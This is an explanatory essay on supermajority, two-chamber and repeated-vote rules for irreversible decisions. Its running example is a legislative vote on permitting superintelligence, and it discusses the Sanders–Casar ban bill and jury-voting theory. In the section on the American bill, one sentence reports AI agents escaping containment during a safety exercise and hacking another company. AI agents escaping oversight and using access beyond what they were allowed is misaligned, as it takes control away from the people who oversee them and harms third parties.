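# Supermajority, repeated-vote and intervening-election rules for irreversible legislative decisions

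## Irreversible decisions and a vote to permit superintelligence

Legislatures pass ordinary laws by simple majority, with more votes for a bill than against it. Most countries set a harder test for a few graver decisions, chiefly constitutional amendments. The test may be a large majority such as two thirds, the agreement of two chambers, or a second vote some months later or after a general election. Lawyers and political theorists have studied these rules mostly as ways of protecting constitutions, but the rules could also govern irreversible decisions. One such decision may be whether to let anyone build superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Lawmakers in Washington and London have recently proposed legislation on this question.

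### Legal and physical reversibility

A decision is legally reversible if the legislature can repeal the law behind it, and physically reversible if people can undo its effects in the world with an acceptable amount of money and effort. Decisions that are easy to reverse in one sense are often hard or impossible to reverse in the other. The United States prohibited alcohol by a constitutional amendment ratified in 1919 and repealed it by another in 1933. Repeal was hard because it took two thirds of each chamber of Congress and three quarters of the states, but once it passed, breweries and bars could reopen in most of the country. By contrast, an ordinary act permitting a dam may pass by one vote, and the next parliament may repeal it by one vote, but the repeal will not bring back a species whose only habitat is under the reservoir.

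A trained AI model resembles the habitat more than the amendment. It is a large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it. If a legislature permitted a company to publish such a file and later repealed that permission, the company could not publish another, but the repeal would not remove copies already on computers abroad or held by people who ignore the law.

A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects at acceptable cost, even after the legislature repeals the law that permitted them. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and it can change over time. Inspectors can order the deletion of a model while it is on one company's servers, but not after someone has copied it elsewhere. Because this can happen without a new vote, a legislature may believe it has permitted only a trial when it has in fact made an irreversible decision.

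Some decisions also remain legally reversible while the people who would reverse them lose the power to do so. In *Constitutional Amendment Procedures*, a guide for constitution drafters from the intergovernmental organization International IDEA, Böckenförde (2017) warns that those in power may change the rules to extend their own tenure or to marginalize the opposition. That danger is a large part of his case for making amendments difficult. The rest concerns haste and partisanship. He argues that a good procedure allows changes that have enough consensus and careful thought behind them, and stops changes that serve short-term or selfish motives. None of this depends on physical irreversibility, so applying such rules to a dam or an AI system needs a separate argument, which starts from what happens when the vote fails.

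### The default and the two errors

An authorization is a legislative act that permits something otherwise prohibited. The default is the outcome if a measure does not get the required votes, which for an authorization is refusal. Legislators can err by permitting what they should have refused (wrongful approval) or by refusing what they should have permitted (wrongful refusal).

A little arithmetic shows how the errors trade off. Let *p* be the probability that the thing is one the legislature ought to refuse, *A* the loss from wrongly approving it and *R* the loss from wrongly refusing it. Approving risks an expected loss of *pA*, and refusing risks (1 − *p*)*R*. Approval is the better bet only when

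*p* < *R* / (*A* + *R*).

If the two losses are equal, the members should approve whenever approval is more likely to be right than wrong. If wrongful approval is 99 times as bad as wrongful refusal, they should approve only when the chance of its being a mistake is below 1 percent. Nobody can put precise values on these quantities for superintelligence, but irreversibility affects the two losses differently. A legislature that refuses this year can vote again next year, so *R* is often just the loss from waiting, whereas *A* is permanent when the decision can't be reversed. This is the basic reason to tilt a voting rule toward refusal. One way to do that is to raise the required majority, which makes wrongful approvals rarer and wrongful refusals more common.

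The weak point in this reasoning is its assumption that refusal does little harm and is effective. If the technology would have cured diseases, some people will die during the delay, and their deaths are as irreversible as the loss of any habitat. Refusal may also fail to prevent the harm, because another country may go ahead. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." If that is right, a national refusal gives up the benefits and avoids few of the dangers. People who think superintelligence would be uncontrollable whoever built it will find this argument less persuasive, and will want an international agreement as well as a domestic refusal. Much of the disagreement over a strict voting rule is about these facts, which no voting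 rule can settle.

### Four families of rule

A supermajority rule sets the required share of votes above one half. Böckenförde writes that three fifths and two thirds are the most common thresholds for constitutional amendments, but concedes that they are somewhat arbitrary, since 65 or 70 percent would work as well. Bicameral concurrence requires two chambers to pass the same text.

Under a repeated-vote rule, the legislature must pass the same text more than once, with time between votes. Estonia, Italy and Jamaica require an interval, while other countries, including Sweden, require a general election between the votes so that the public can replace members before the next vote. Expiry rules apply after approval. A sunset clause ends a law or permission on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it, which is called reauthorization. Constitutions often combine these devices, and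 some also require a referendum or the consent of states or provinces.

### Two thirds of what?

A voting rule needs to specify whether the required share is of all members or only of those who vote. In Sweden's 349-seat parliament, the Riksdag, more than half of all members is 175 and two thirds is 233. If the rule counts only those who vote, the required numbers fall as more members abstain or stay away.

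| Members voting | More than half of those voting | Two thirds of those voting | Two thirds of all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349 | 175 | 233 | 233 |
| 300 | 151 | 200 | 233 |
| 240 | 121 | 160 | 233 |
| 180 | 91 | 120 | 233 |

If 240 members vote, a two-thirds majority is 160 votes, fifteen short of a bare majority of the chamber. Whenever 261 or fewer members vote, a measure can meet this seemingly demanding threshold with the support of a minority of the members.

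When a rule requires a share of all members, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Böckenförde gives the example of a 100-member body in which 60 vote for a proposal, 20 vote against and 20 abstain. The proposal wins three quarters of the votes cast but fails a rule that requires two thirds of all members, which is 67. India combines the two methods by requiring an amendment to win two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members.

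The counting base also determines the blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop a measure. If passing it requires two thirds of all members, 117 members of the Riksdag can block it by staying away. If it requires two thirds of those voting and 240 members vote, blocking takes 81 votes against. For an irreversible authorization, it matters a good deal whether absent or undecided members count toward refusal.

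### A prohibition with conditions and no voting rule

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives its full wording and the definition of superintelligence used above. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Republican strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described the call as only a demand for adequate safety measures,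 not a ban in the usual sense. Bengio accepted that advances in AI could help to solve major global problems, so one can support the call and still take wrongful refusal seriously.

The signatories propose prohibition as the default and set two conditions for lifting it, but they name no voting rule. The Statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree, how many could dissent without breaking the consensus, or whether the public would consent through a poll, a referendum or its elected representatives. These gaps are understandable in a single sentence meant to attract signatures from left and right, but a legislature would have to fill them before it could apply the conditions.

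In the poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. If the same share ever favored going ahead, that would satisfy a three-fifths rule but fail a two-thirds rule, so the outcome would depend on the missing number. Reasonable people could disagree about whether 64 percent counts as strong support. The poll is also weak evidence of settled opinion because the institute has a position on the issue. Its president, Max Tegmark, read the poll as showing that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but the underlying finding is that 5 percent support the current state of unregulated development, which is a different question from whether people want a race.

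### Why prohibition has to come first

An authorization rule restrains developers only if superintelligence is prohibited by default. Suppose that in the same 349-seat chamber, 200 members want superintelligence forbidden, 149 want it allowed, and any law on the subject needs two thirds of all members, or 233 votes. If the law already forbids superintelligence, the 149 members are too few to authorize it, and the prohibition stands. If the law is silent, developers need no authorization, and they can keep building because a ban would get only 200 votes and fail.

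United States law does not address whether a company may build superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026, Associated Press) reports that Congress has done little to restrain the industry. A rule requiring a two-thirds vote to authorize superintelligence would have no effect if adopted on its own, because companies do not need authorization from Congress to build it.

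Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a law that would change the default. Early in September 2026, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. The announcement cited an incident that summer in which, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The two lawmakers unveiled the bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 23. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

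The bill's reach depends on how it defines superintelligence, and accounts of the definition differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or be easily modified to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the test as beating human performance in most domains or tasks. The difference matters because a system that merely equals people is usually called artificial general intelligence, which several companies are openly trying to build. In both accounts, the definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

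Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill uses only the second kind of test. It targets systems that endanger national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law.

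The ban in the American bill is "permanent" in that it has no end date, but Congress could still lift it. The sponsors' summary contains no procedure for doing so, such as a special majority, a second vote or a finding by scientists. Without one, an ordinary later statute would suffice, passed by a majority of those voting in each chamber and signed by the president. In the Senate, opponents can usually insist on 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, but that rule applies to most bills, including the ban, so for now it favors the developers. One Congress could thus enact the ban and the next could authorize what it prohibited by the same narrow margin. Making the ban harder to lift would raise the problem of entrenchment, which means protecting a law by making it harder to repeal than an ordinary law is to pass.

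Sanders included an exit clause in an earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress enacts laws that meet a list of conditions, including federal review of AI products before release and protection for workers and for consumers' electricity bills. The bill repeats the Statement on Superintelligence in its findings but does not turn the Statement's two conditions into legal tests. One of the new laws must also expressly terminate the moratorium. This requirement makes the decision to resume visible, since nobody could claim that the moratorium had lapsed by implication. It doesn't raise the number of votes needed, and a later majority that disliked the conditions could repeal them along with the rest of the act.

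The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would end without a vote in Congress. It covers systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, and Stan reports that it would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call adds that they would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public release. The department would also enforce the ban on superintelligence, so its officials would presumably decide, at least at first, whether a new system counts as superintelligence. If they wrongly decided that it did not, the developer could go ahead with a charter and without a vote in Congress.

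## Supermajority requirements

The trade-off between wrongful approval and wrongful refusal gives a legislature a reason to require more than a bare majority for an irreversible decision, but it doesn't determine how large the majority should be. Rousseau's rule of thumb, from 1762, was that the graver the question, the closer the winning side should come to unanimity, although a majority of one should be enough when a decision can't wait. Modern practice roughly follows this rule. Pongou and Tondji (2020), in *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity*, give the example of impeachment in the United States, where the House of Representatives can charge an official by simple majority but the Senate needs two thirds to remove one. Some constitutions also set higher thresholds for particular acts, such as giving up territory. Theorists have tried to justify the rule of thumb, but several have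 ended up defending simple majority instead.

### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, treat the choice of a voting rule as a problem for one self-interested person who does not yet know what the group will vote on. Their argument has three premises:

1. A group can make decisions that harm members who did not agree to them. The more members who must agree, the less of this harm a person should expect. Under unanimity the expected harm is zero, because anyone can veto a decision that would hurt them.
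2. Agreement takes time and bargaining. This cost rises with the number of people who must agree, and rises very steeply near unanimity.
3. A person who cannot predict which side they will be on will want the rule with the lowest total of the two expected costs.

The best rule therefore depends on the stakes. The invented figures below illustrate the argument for a group of 100.

| Votes required | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of agreeing | Total | Total if being outvoted costs ten times as much |
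|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 60 | 10 | 70 | 610 |
| 67 | 35 | 20 | 55 | 370 |
| 90 | 10 | 80 | 90 | 180 |

At the original stakes, 67 votes is the best of the three rules. When being outvoted does ten times as much harm, 90 is better, even though agreement takes just as much work to reach. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expect people to want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property or basic rights. They mention towns that require near-consensus among the neighbors before the zoning board can change the permitted use of a plot. In their view, requiring 51 percent is not much better than requiring 49 percent, unless someone can show that the harm of being outvoted or the effort of reaching agreement changes sharply at one half.

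The paper acknowledges that its argument fails where people can predict who will win. A dominant group that expects to keep winning has no reason to accept a rule that protects the losers. Divided societies have a related problem. Their members have the most to fear from one another, so they want decisions to require near-unanimity, but near-unanimity is hardest to reach in such societies.

Unanimity minimizes the costs that a group imposes on its members only if getting an unwanted decision is much worse than missing a wanted one. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae showed that if the two are equally bad, majority rule gives a person the best chance of ending up on the winning side. He also pointed out that universal consent is impossible once people disagree about whether to act, because inaction is then imposed on those who wanted action. For example, vetoing a dam that would stop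 floods harms families in the flood plain, while building it harms families in the valley that the reservoir would cover.

Rae's objection works well against a general preference for unanimity but less well against supermajority requirements for irreversible decisions, where supporters of a higher threshold claim that the two errors are unequal. They have to show this for the decision in question, and it won't be true of every large or controversial project.

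### May's theorem and neutrality

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must always give a result, which can be a tie. It must treat all voters alike (anonymity) and both options alike (neutrality). If there is a tie and one voter switches toward an option, that option must win.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means only the number of votes on each side can matter. Suppose the votes are equal and the rule selects approval. If every voter changed sides, the numbers would be the same, so the rule would still select approval, but neutrality requires it to select refusal. Equal votes must therefore produce a tie. By the last condition, one extra vote breaks the tie, so the side with more votes always wins.

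A two-thirds rule meets the anonymity condition but not neutrality, because it favors one option and therefore the members who prefer that option. Under this rule, a 100-member legislature refuses a dam whether 60 members want to approve it or 60 want to refuse it.

Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* answers that a departure from neutrality needs a justification and often has one. For example, a person who tends to overeat may sensibly make it harder to decide to eat than to decide not to. The economics article *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (2008) similarly concedes in a note that, although neutrality is hard to dispute when people choose between candidates for office, one might want to favor the status quo for constitutional amendments.

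Neutrality makes sense when swapping the two options would leave the stakes unchanged, but the stakes differ when only one of the two possible errors is permanent. May's theorem is not an objection to favoring refusal in such a case, because it identifies majority rule as the rule that satisfies neutrality but doesn't establish that every decision should be neutral.

### Does a higher threshold protect minorities?

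In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects that supermajority rules give votes unequal weight. Under a two-thirds rule, for example, one no vote cancels two yes votes. She argues that democracies should presume citizens' judgments to be of equal merit, and that weighting them unequally is an affront to citizens' dignity. She concludes that majority rule should be the starting point.

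Schwartzberg allows exceptions where the bias has a moral or factual warrant, as with the jury. The usual reason for favoring acquittal is that punishing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one, which doesn't require believing that jurors who vote to acquit are wiser than the rest. A legislature could likewise defend a high threshold for an irreversible authorization on the grounds that wrongly granting it is worse than wrongly refusing it, without implying that the minority is wiser than the majority.

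Schwartzberg's other complaint is that a supermajority threshold protects whatever already exists, good or bad. Southern senators used the filibuster against civil rights bills. The Equal Rights Amendment to the United States Constitution fell three states short of the required 38 in 1982, and she calculates that seven votes in three state senates made the difference. In British Columbia in 2005, a new electoral system won 57.7 percent of the vote and a majority in 77 of 79 districts, but failed because the government had required 60 percent province-wide. The potential harm from error would not easily justify that last threshold. Voters who disliked the new system could have changed it back, so a mistaken approval would have done fairly little harm.

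The political scientist Anthony McGann denies that higher thresholds protect minorities in general. Consider a body of eight members in groups of three, three and two. Under majority rule a proposal needs five votes, so any two groups can pass it, and the smallest group is as useful a partner as the others. If the requirement rises to six, a proposal needs both larger groups, and they can pass it without the smallest, which therefore loses all its influence.

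McGann also argues that majority rule best protects someone who fears ending up in the worst position. Majorities shift, so today's losers can find new allies and overturn what hurt them. A higher threshold makes this harder and can leave people stuck with worse outcomes. The argument is strong for ordinary legislation, but it assumes that a later vote can repair the damage, which it can't once the reservoir has flooded the habitat. McGann's reasoning therefore suggests requiring a high threshold to permit an irreversible action, but only a simple majority to withdraw that permission while withdrawal still does some good.

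He also warns that members who make refusal the default should not assume that the status quo will always have the effects it has today. A legislature can protect the text of a law, but the effects of that text change as technology and court rulings change. A right to keep weapons, for instance, has different consequences when the weapons improve.

### The 64 percent theorem

Voting among three or more options can produce cycles. Suppose there are three equal factions. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two thirds of the voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever option the group adopts, two thirds of its members want to replace it with another.

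*Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) generalized their 1988 result on how large a majority must be to prevent this. It gives conditions under which no alternative can win 64 percent of the vote against the average voter's favorite option. In the simplest version, each possible law is a point in a space with one dimension for each issue, and each voter prefers whichever option is nearer to their favorite point. These favorite points must also be spread fairly regularly, thinning out from a single center without separate clusters.

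The 64 percent figure comes from geometry. When the average position faces a rival, a straight boundary halfway between the two separates their supporters. For spreads of this kind, any straight boundary leaves at least 1/*e* of the voters, about 36.8 percent, on the side that contains the average. A rival can therefore win at most about 63.2 percent, or 64 percent when rounded up.

The theorem concerns whether a proposal can survive challenges. It does not account for the damage done if the proposal is a mistake, so it does not justify a threshold of about two thirds for irreversible decisions, although it is sometimes read that way. A single yes-or-no vote cannot produce a cycle, so the result is relevant only when members disagree about the terms of an authorization, such as the height of the dam and the compensation for the valley. Even then the assumptions may fail. The three factions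 above form separate clusters, and each winning majority is two thirds, so a 64 percent rule would not stop the cycle. Parliaments divided into disciplined parties look more like those factions than like a smooth distribution of individual opinions.

The required majority also depends on procedure. Pongou and Tondji compare a single vote against the status quo with a process in which sponsors can amend or withdraw a proposal before the final vote. With three options and voters who may be indifferent between some of them, guaranteeing stability requires a two-thirds majority under the first procedure but only a simple majority under the second. If no voter is indifferent between any two options, a simple majority is enough under the second procedure for any number of options.

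### A threshold from the cost of errors

A more direct approach is to work out how confident the legislature should be before approving, given the harm from each kind of error, and then how many yes votes would justify that confidence. Suppose that, before the vote, approval and refusal are equally likely to be the right decision. Each of *n* members independently judges correctly with probability *q*, which is more than one half, and votes accordingly. A wrongful approval is *L* times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

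With *q* = 0.55, a member is 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, times as likely to vote yes when approval is right as when it is wrong. Each yes vote therefore multiplies the odds that approval is right by 1.22, and each no vote divides them by the same number. If *k* members vote yes and *n* − *k* vote no, the exponent is the difference between them, 2*k* − *n*. Approval is the better bet when the resulting odds are at least *L* to 1:

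(*q* / (1 − *q*))^(2*k* − *n*) ≥ *L*

If a chamber has 349 members who are each right 55 percent of the time, and a wrongful approval is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, approval should require 192 yes votes. The odds that approval is right are about 1,120 to 1 with 192 yes votes, but only about 750 to 1 with 191, which is below the required 1,000 to 1. The threshold is 55 percent of the chamber, a surprisingly small majority for such unequal stakes. The next table gives the number of yes votes needed under other assumptions.

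| Chance that each member is right | *L* = 10 | *L* = 100 | *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 204 (58%) | 233 (67%) | 261 (75%) |
| 55% | 181 (52%) | 186 (53%) | 192 (55%) |
| 60% | 178 (51%) | 181 (52%) | 184 (53%) |

The required majority is more sensitive to the members' accuracy than to the stakes. If members are barely more accurate than a coin toss, a two-thirds rule fits a decision where wrongly approving is 100 times as bad as wrongly rejecting. If they are right 60 percent of the time, a lead of 19 votes is enough even when wrongly approving is 1,000 times as bad. Less favorable starting odds don't change much either. If the chance that approval is right was only one in ten before the vote, the main example requires 198 votes instead of 192.

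The formula also shows that the lead of yes votes over no votes matters, not the fraction voting yes. In the main example the lead must be 35, which means a unanimous vote in a committee of 35 but 68 votes (67 percent) in a chamber of 101. A two-thirds rule therefore sets a different standard of proof in bodies of different sizes.

The same supermajority fraction can be harder to reach in a larger voting body. Dixon and Holden (2009), in *Amending the Constitution*, argue that the growth of Congress and the other voting bodies has made the United States amendment rule stricter, although the fractions are the same as in 1789, because chance has more influence in small groups. If each member independently has a 60 percent chance of supporting an amendment, a senate of 26, its size when there were thirteen states, will reach two thirds about 23 percent of the time, and a senate of 100 about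 9 percent of the time.

Absent members complicate the calculation. If a member misses the vote because of illness, the absence is not evidence about the dam, and the formula can leave that member out. But a member may also stay away to avoid offending a powerful sponsor. Vermeule (2005) notes in *Absolute Voting Rules* that when the threshold is a share of all members, such absentees can help defeat a measure without openly opposing it. Jeremy Bentham condemned this kind of absence as an evasion of duty, but Vermeule thinks it can be useful when the pressure comes from a narrow interest group rather than the public. This is some reason to count absences as refusals when an authorization is irreversible, although doing so makes it harder to tell who refused and why.

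### When members vote as blocs

If 233 of the 349 members in the main example had voted yes, just enough to meet a two-thirds rule, the formula would put the odds that approval is right at about 16 billion to 1. These odds are far too high because the formula treats the 349 votes as independent pieces of evidence.

Suppose instead that the members belong to eight parties, that each party's leaders decide how it votes, and that each party is right 55 percent of the time. The vote then reflects only eight judgments. If all eight parties vote yes, the odds are 1.22 to the eighth power, or about 5 to 1. Even a 349 to 0 vote therefore falls far short of the 1,000 to 1 that the stakes require, and no higher threshold is possible. For a unanimous vote to reach 1,000 to 1, each party would have to be right about 70 percent of the time.

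Real chambers fall somewhere between these extremes. Members of a party sometimes disagree, and members of different parties may make the same mistake because they all relied on the same expert report. But the comparison shows that independence of judgment matters more than the fraction. If thirty-five people who are each right 55 percent of the time work separately and all favor approval, their agreement provides as much evidence as the 192 to 157 vote. A legislature that wants a supermajority to be good evidence for a decision should allow a free vote, in which parties do not instruct their members, and commission assessments from groups that don't share data or funding. If parties continue to vote as blocs, raising the requirement from three fifths to two thirds may change only which party leader has to agree.

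### Strategic voting under unanimity

The formula also assumes that members vote as their own evidence suggests. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), the political economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer asked what happens if members do not. They studied a criminal jury, where conviction corresponds to approval and acquittal to refusal.

Under unanimity, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if every other juror votes to convict. A calculating juror will therefore consider what it would mean if the other eleven had seen the evidence and voted to convict. The defendant would probably be guilty, even if the juror's own impression was of innocence, so the juror may vote to convict. But the other jurors can reason in the same way, and then their votes contain less information than each juror supposed. All twelve may vote to convict because each is relying on the others to be cautious.

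In one example, six jurors each receive a private clue that is right 70 percent of the time. Guilt and innocence are equally likely, and the jurors consider convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one. When conviction requires a unanimous vote, jurors whose clue indicates innocence still vote to convict about 65 percent of the time in the model's equilibrium.

| Rule and behavior | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
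|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, jurors follow their own clues | 0.1% | 88% |
| Unanimity, jurors vote strategically | 19% | 48% |
| Four votes of six, jurors follow their own clues | 7% | 26% |

Strategic jurors thus make both errors more often under unanimity than under the four-vote rule. As the jury grows, the chance of error goes to zero under every rule that requires a fixed fraction of votes short of unanimity, but the chance of convicting an innocent person under unanimity does not go to zero, a result that *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the Jury Paradox.

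How strongly this counts against unanimity for irreversible decisions depends on how seriously voters take the danger. In a very large jury with the same clues, the model gives a wrongful conviction rate of about 23 percent if jurors consider wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad. If they consider a wrongful conviction nine times as bad, the rate falls to about half a percent, but they also acquit about 90 percent of guilty defendants. Legislators who all properly feared an irreversible mistake would therefore err mainly by rejecting good proposals. The paradox is more dangerous when legislators lack that fear and each assumes that somebody must have checked a proposal with so many supporters.

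Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) replied that the model leaves out two features of real trials: jurors talk before voting, and a divided jury usually leads to a mistrial and perhaps a new trial, so one dissenter does not secure an acquittal. Both points apply to legislatures, which debate before they vote and can take up a rejected bill again. But in Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), Feddersen suggested that unanimity does not promote discussion as well as some people have thought.

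### What happened in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory with groups of three and six people. Participants had private information about which of two states was true, and voted on a decision equivalent to conviction or acquittal. The experimenters varied whether conviction needed a majority or unanimity, and whether members could deliberate before voting. As the theory predicts, a large fraction of participants under unanimity voted to convict when their own information indicated innocence.

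The group verdicts, however, went against the prediction. McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of Jury Decisions* (2000), a working paper on the experiment, reports that groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. A model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes could account for both findings. Mistakes matter so much under unanimity because one stray vote to acquit blocks a conviction. In the six-juror example above, a juror votes to convict an innocent defendant about 76 percent of the time. If error or caution reduced that to 65 percent, the share of innocent defendants convicted would fall from 19 percent to under 8 percent.

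People seem to vote strategically even when they don't know the exact odds. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) withheld the explicit probabilities that experimenters normally provide, and participants still voted strategically. This suggests that individuals do reason as Feddersen and Pesendorfer described, though the effect on group decisions is less certain.

Discussion changes the results considerably. Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, ran a similar experiment with groups of nine under simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, and varied whether members had common or conflicting interests. When members could not communicate, the three rules led to different outcomes, much as the theory predicts. When they could exchange messages before voting, most revealed their private information honestly,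 the differences between the rules shrank, and the groups made better decisions.

This suggests that sharing evidence may help a legislature more than adjusting the threshold. But the participants had no parties, donors or careers to protect, so they had less reason than legislators to hide what they knew. Discussion also makes the final count harder to interpret. After members have pooled their information, a unanimous vote may reflect one persuasive report that everyone heard rather than hundreds of separate judgments.

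### Hold-outs

High thresholds also allow members to sell their votes. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's book, explains why. Suppose a project would bring a group of 100 people a gain of $100 million, and all of them must consent. Each person's consent is worth the full $100 million, because nobody gets anything without it, so each has a reason to demand most of the gain. If only 80 must consent, someone else can replace a stubborn member. The chapter gives the example of towns where objections from 20 percent of nearby property owners can stop a zoning change. An owner there who refuses a reasonable offer has to fear that too few neighbors will object too.

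A single legislator can hold out for concessions even when a rule does not require unanimity. In December 2009 the Democrats needed all 60 of their votes in the United States Senate to end debate on health care reform. Ben Nelson of Nebraska agreed to cast the last vote after party leaders added a provision under which the federal government would pay for his state's expansion of Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. Congress removed the provision the following year after a public outcry.

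Payments of this kind are not always objectionable. If a dam will flood a farmer's land, the power to refuse helps the farmer obtain compensation, which is the protection Buchanan and Tullock had in mind. But a member from a distant district who has no objection to the dam can use the same power to get a new road. Irreversible decisions can also harm endangered species or people not yet born, and payments to legislators' districts do nothing for them. Nor is a vote obtained with a road evidence that the dam is safe, so if a sponsor buys the last twenty votes, the supermajority is weaker evidence of safety than its size suggests.

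Members may also block changes they would welcome. In experiments published in 1987, Laing and Slotznick found that a minority with a veto sometimes defends a status quo it dislikes, because it fears that one change would lead to others that are worse. A group that would accept a small test dam by itself might vote against it for this reason.

When a failed vote leads to another vote and delay harms the voters, those who are more willing to wait have more power. Kwiek (2012), in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, modeled a committee that votes repeatedly until one of two options reaches the required majority. The median voter determines the result under simple majority, but a supermajority requirement shifts that power to voters with more extreme opinions. Kwiek does not consider this purely a defect, because the result under simple majority does not depend on how strongly people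 feel.

Some of this pressure could improve the proposal. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) points out that research on strategic voting has mostly treated the proposal as fixed, while in practice the voting rule also affects what sponsors propose. A sponsor who needs two thirds of the vote may have to offer a safer design to win over the doubters. But the sponsor may equally find it cheaper to win their votes by funding roads, and the threshold itself gives no reason to prefer the safer design.

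### Evidence from votes on taxes

Direct evidence on how supermajority rules affect legislation comes largely from American state taxes. Schwartzberg counts sixteen states that require a supermajority to raise them. Comparing those states with the others would be misleading, because voters who dislike taxes might both adopt such a rule and elect legislators who would keep taxes low without it.

In *Supermajority Voting Requirements for Tax Increases*, the economist Brian Knight (2000) tried to separate the effect of the rule from the attitudes that lead states to adopt it. He compared each state with itself over time to remove lasting differences between states. He also used instrumental variables, factors that influence whether a state adopts the rule but should not otherwise affect its taxes. He concluded that the requirements had significantly reduced taxes.

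Knight's finding is good evidence that a supermajority rule can change what a legislature does. It is weaker evidence about irreversible decisions, because a state that sets a tax too low can raise it later. The study also measured how much tax the states levied and did not test whether the increases they gave up would have been mistakes. Fewer approvals mean fewer wrongful approvals only if the extra votes are harder to collect for bad proposals than for good ones. There is little reason to expect that when members vote with their party or trade their votes for favors.

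## Approval by two chambers

A constitution can require two chambers to pass the same text, each by simple majority, instead of raising the threshold in one chamber. About 80 countries have a two-chamber, or bicameral, legislature, according to International IDEA. Each vote needs only just over half, but winning both can be harder than winning a single two-thirds vote.

### Two simple majorities

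In a legislature with two chambers of 100 members each, all of whom vote, a bill needs 51 votes in each chamber. Fifty members of one chamber, a quarter of all legislators, can therefore block it. In a single chamber of 200 with a two-thirds rule, a bill needs 134 votes, so 67 members are needed to block it. In the two-chamber legislature, however, 50 opponents are enough only if they all sit in the same chamber. If opponents are split evenly between the chambers, 98 of them cannot block a bill, because the other 51 members of each chamber can pass it.

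| Opponents among 200 legislators | Two chambers, all opponents in one | Two chambers, opponents split evenly | One chamber, two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 50 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 67 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 98 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 100 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The blocking group can be even smaller when the chambers differ in size. In the United States Congress, 51 senators, fewer than a tenth of the 535 members, can defeat a bill.

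The political scientist Adam Przeworski worked out how the required majority depends on where supporters sit. Przeworski (2009), in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations*, credits the basic point to the legal scholar Saul Levmore, who made it in *Bicameralism* (1992). Imagine electing one large body and then dividing its members into two chambers. If the division has nothing to do with their views on a bill, a bare majority of the whole body will also be a majority in each chamber. If supporters are overrepresented in the lower chamber, the share of all legislators who must support the bill rises to

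½ × (1 − *p\**) / (1 − *p*),

where *p\** is the lower chamber's share of all seats and *p* is the share of the bill's supporters who sit there. With equal chambers, the formula gives two thirds when *p* is 62.5 percent. In whole numbers, the bill then needs 136 supporters, 85 in the lower chamber and 51 in the upper. In Congress, where the House has 81 percent of the seats, the requirement reaches two thirds once about 86 percent of a bill's supporters are in the House.

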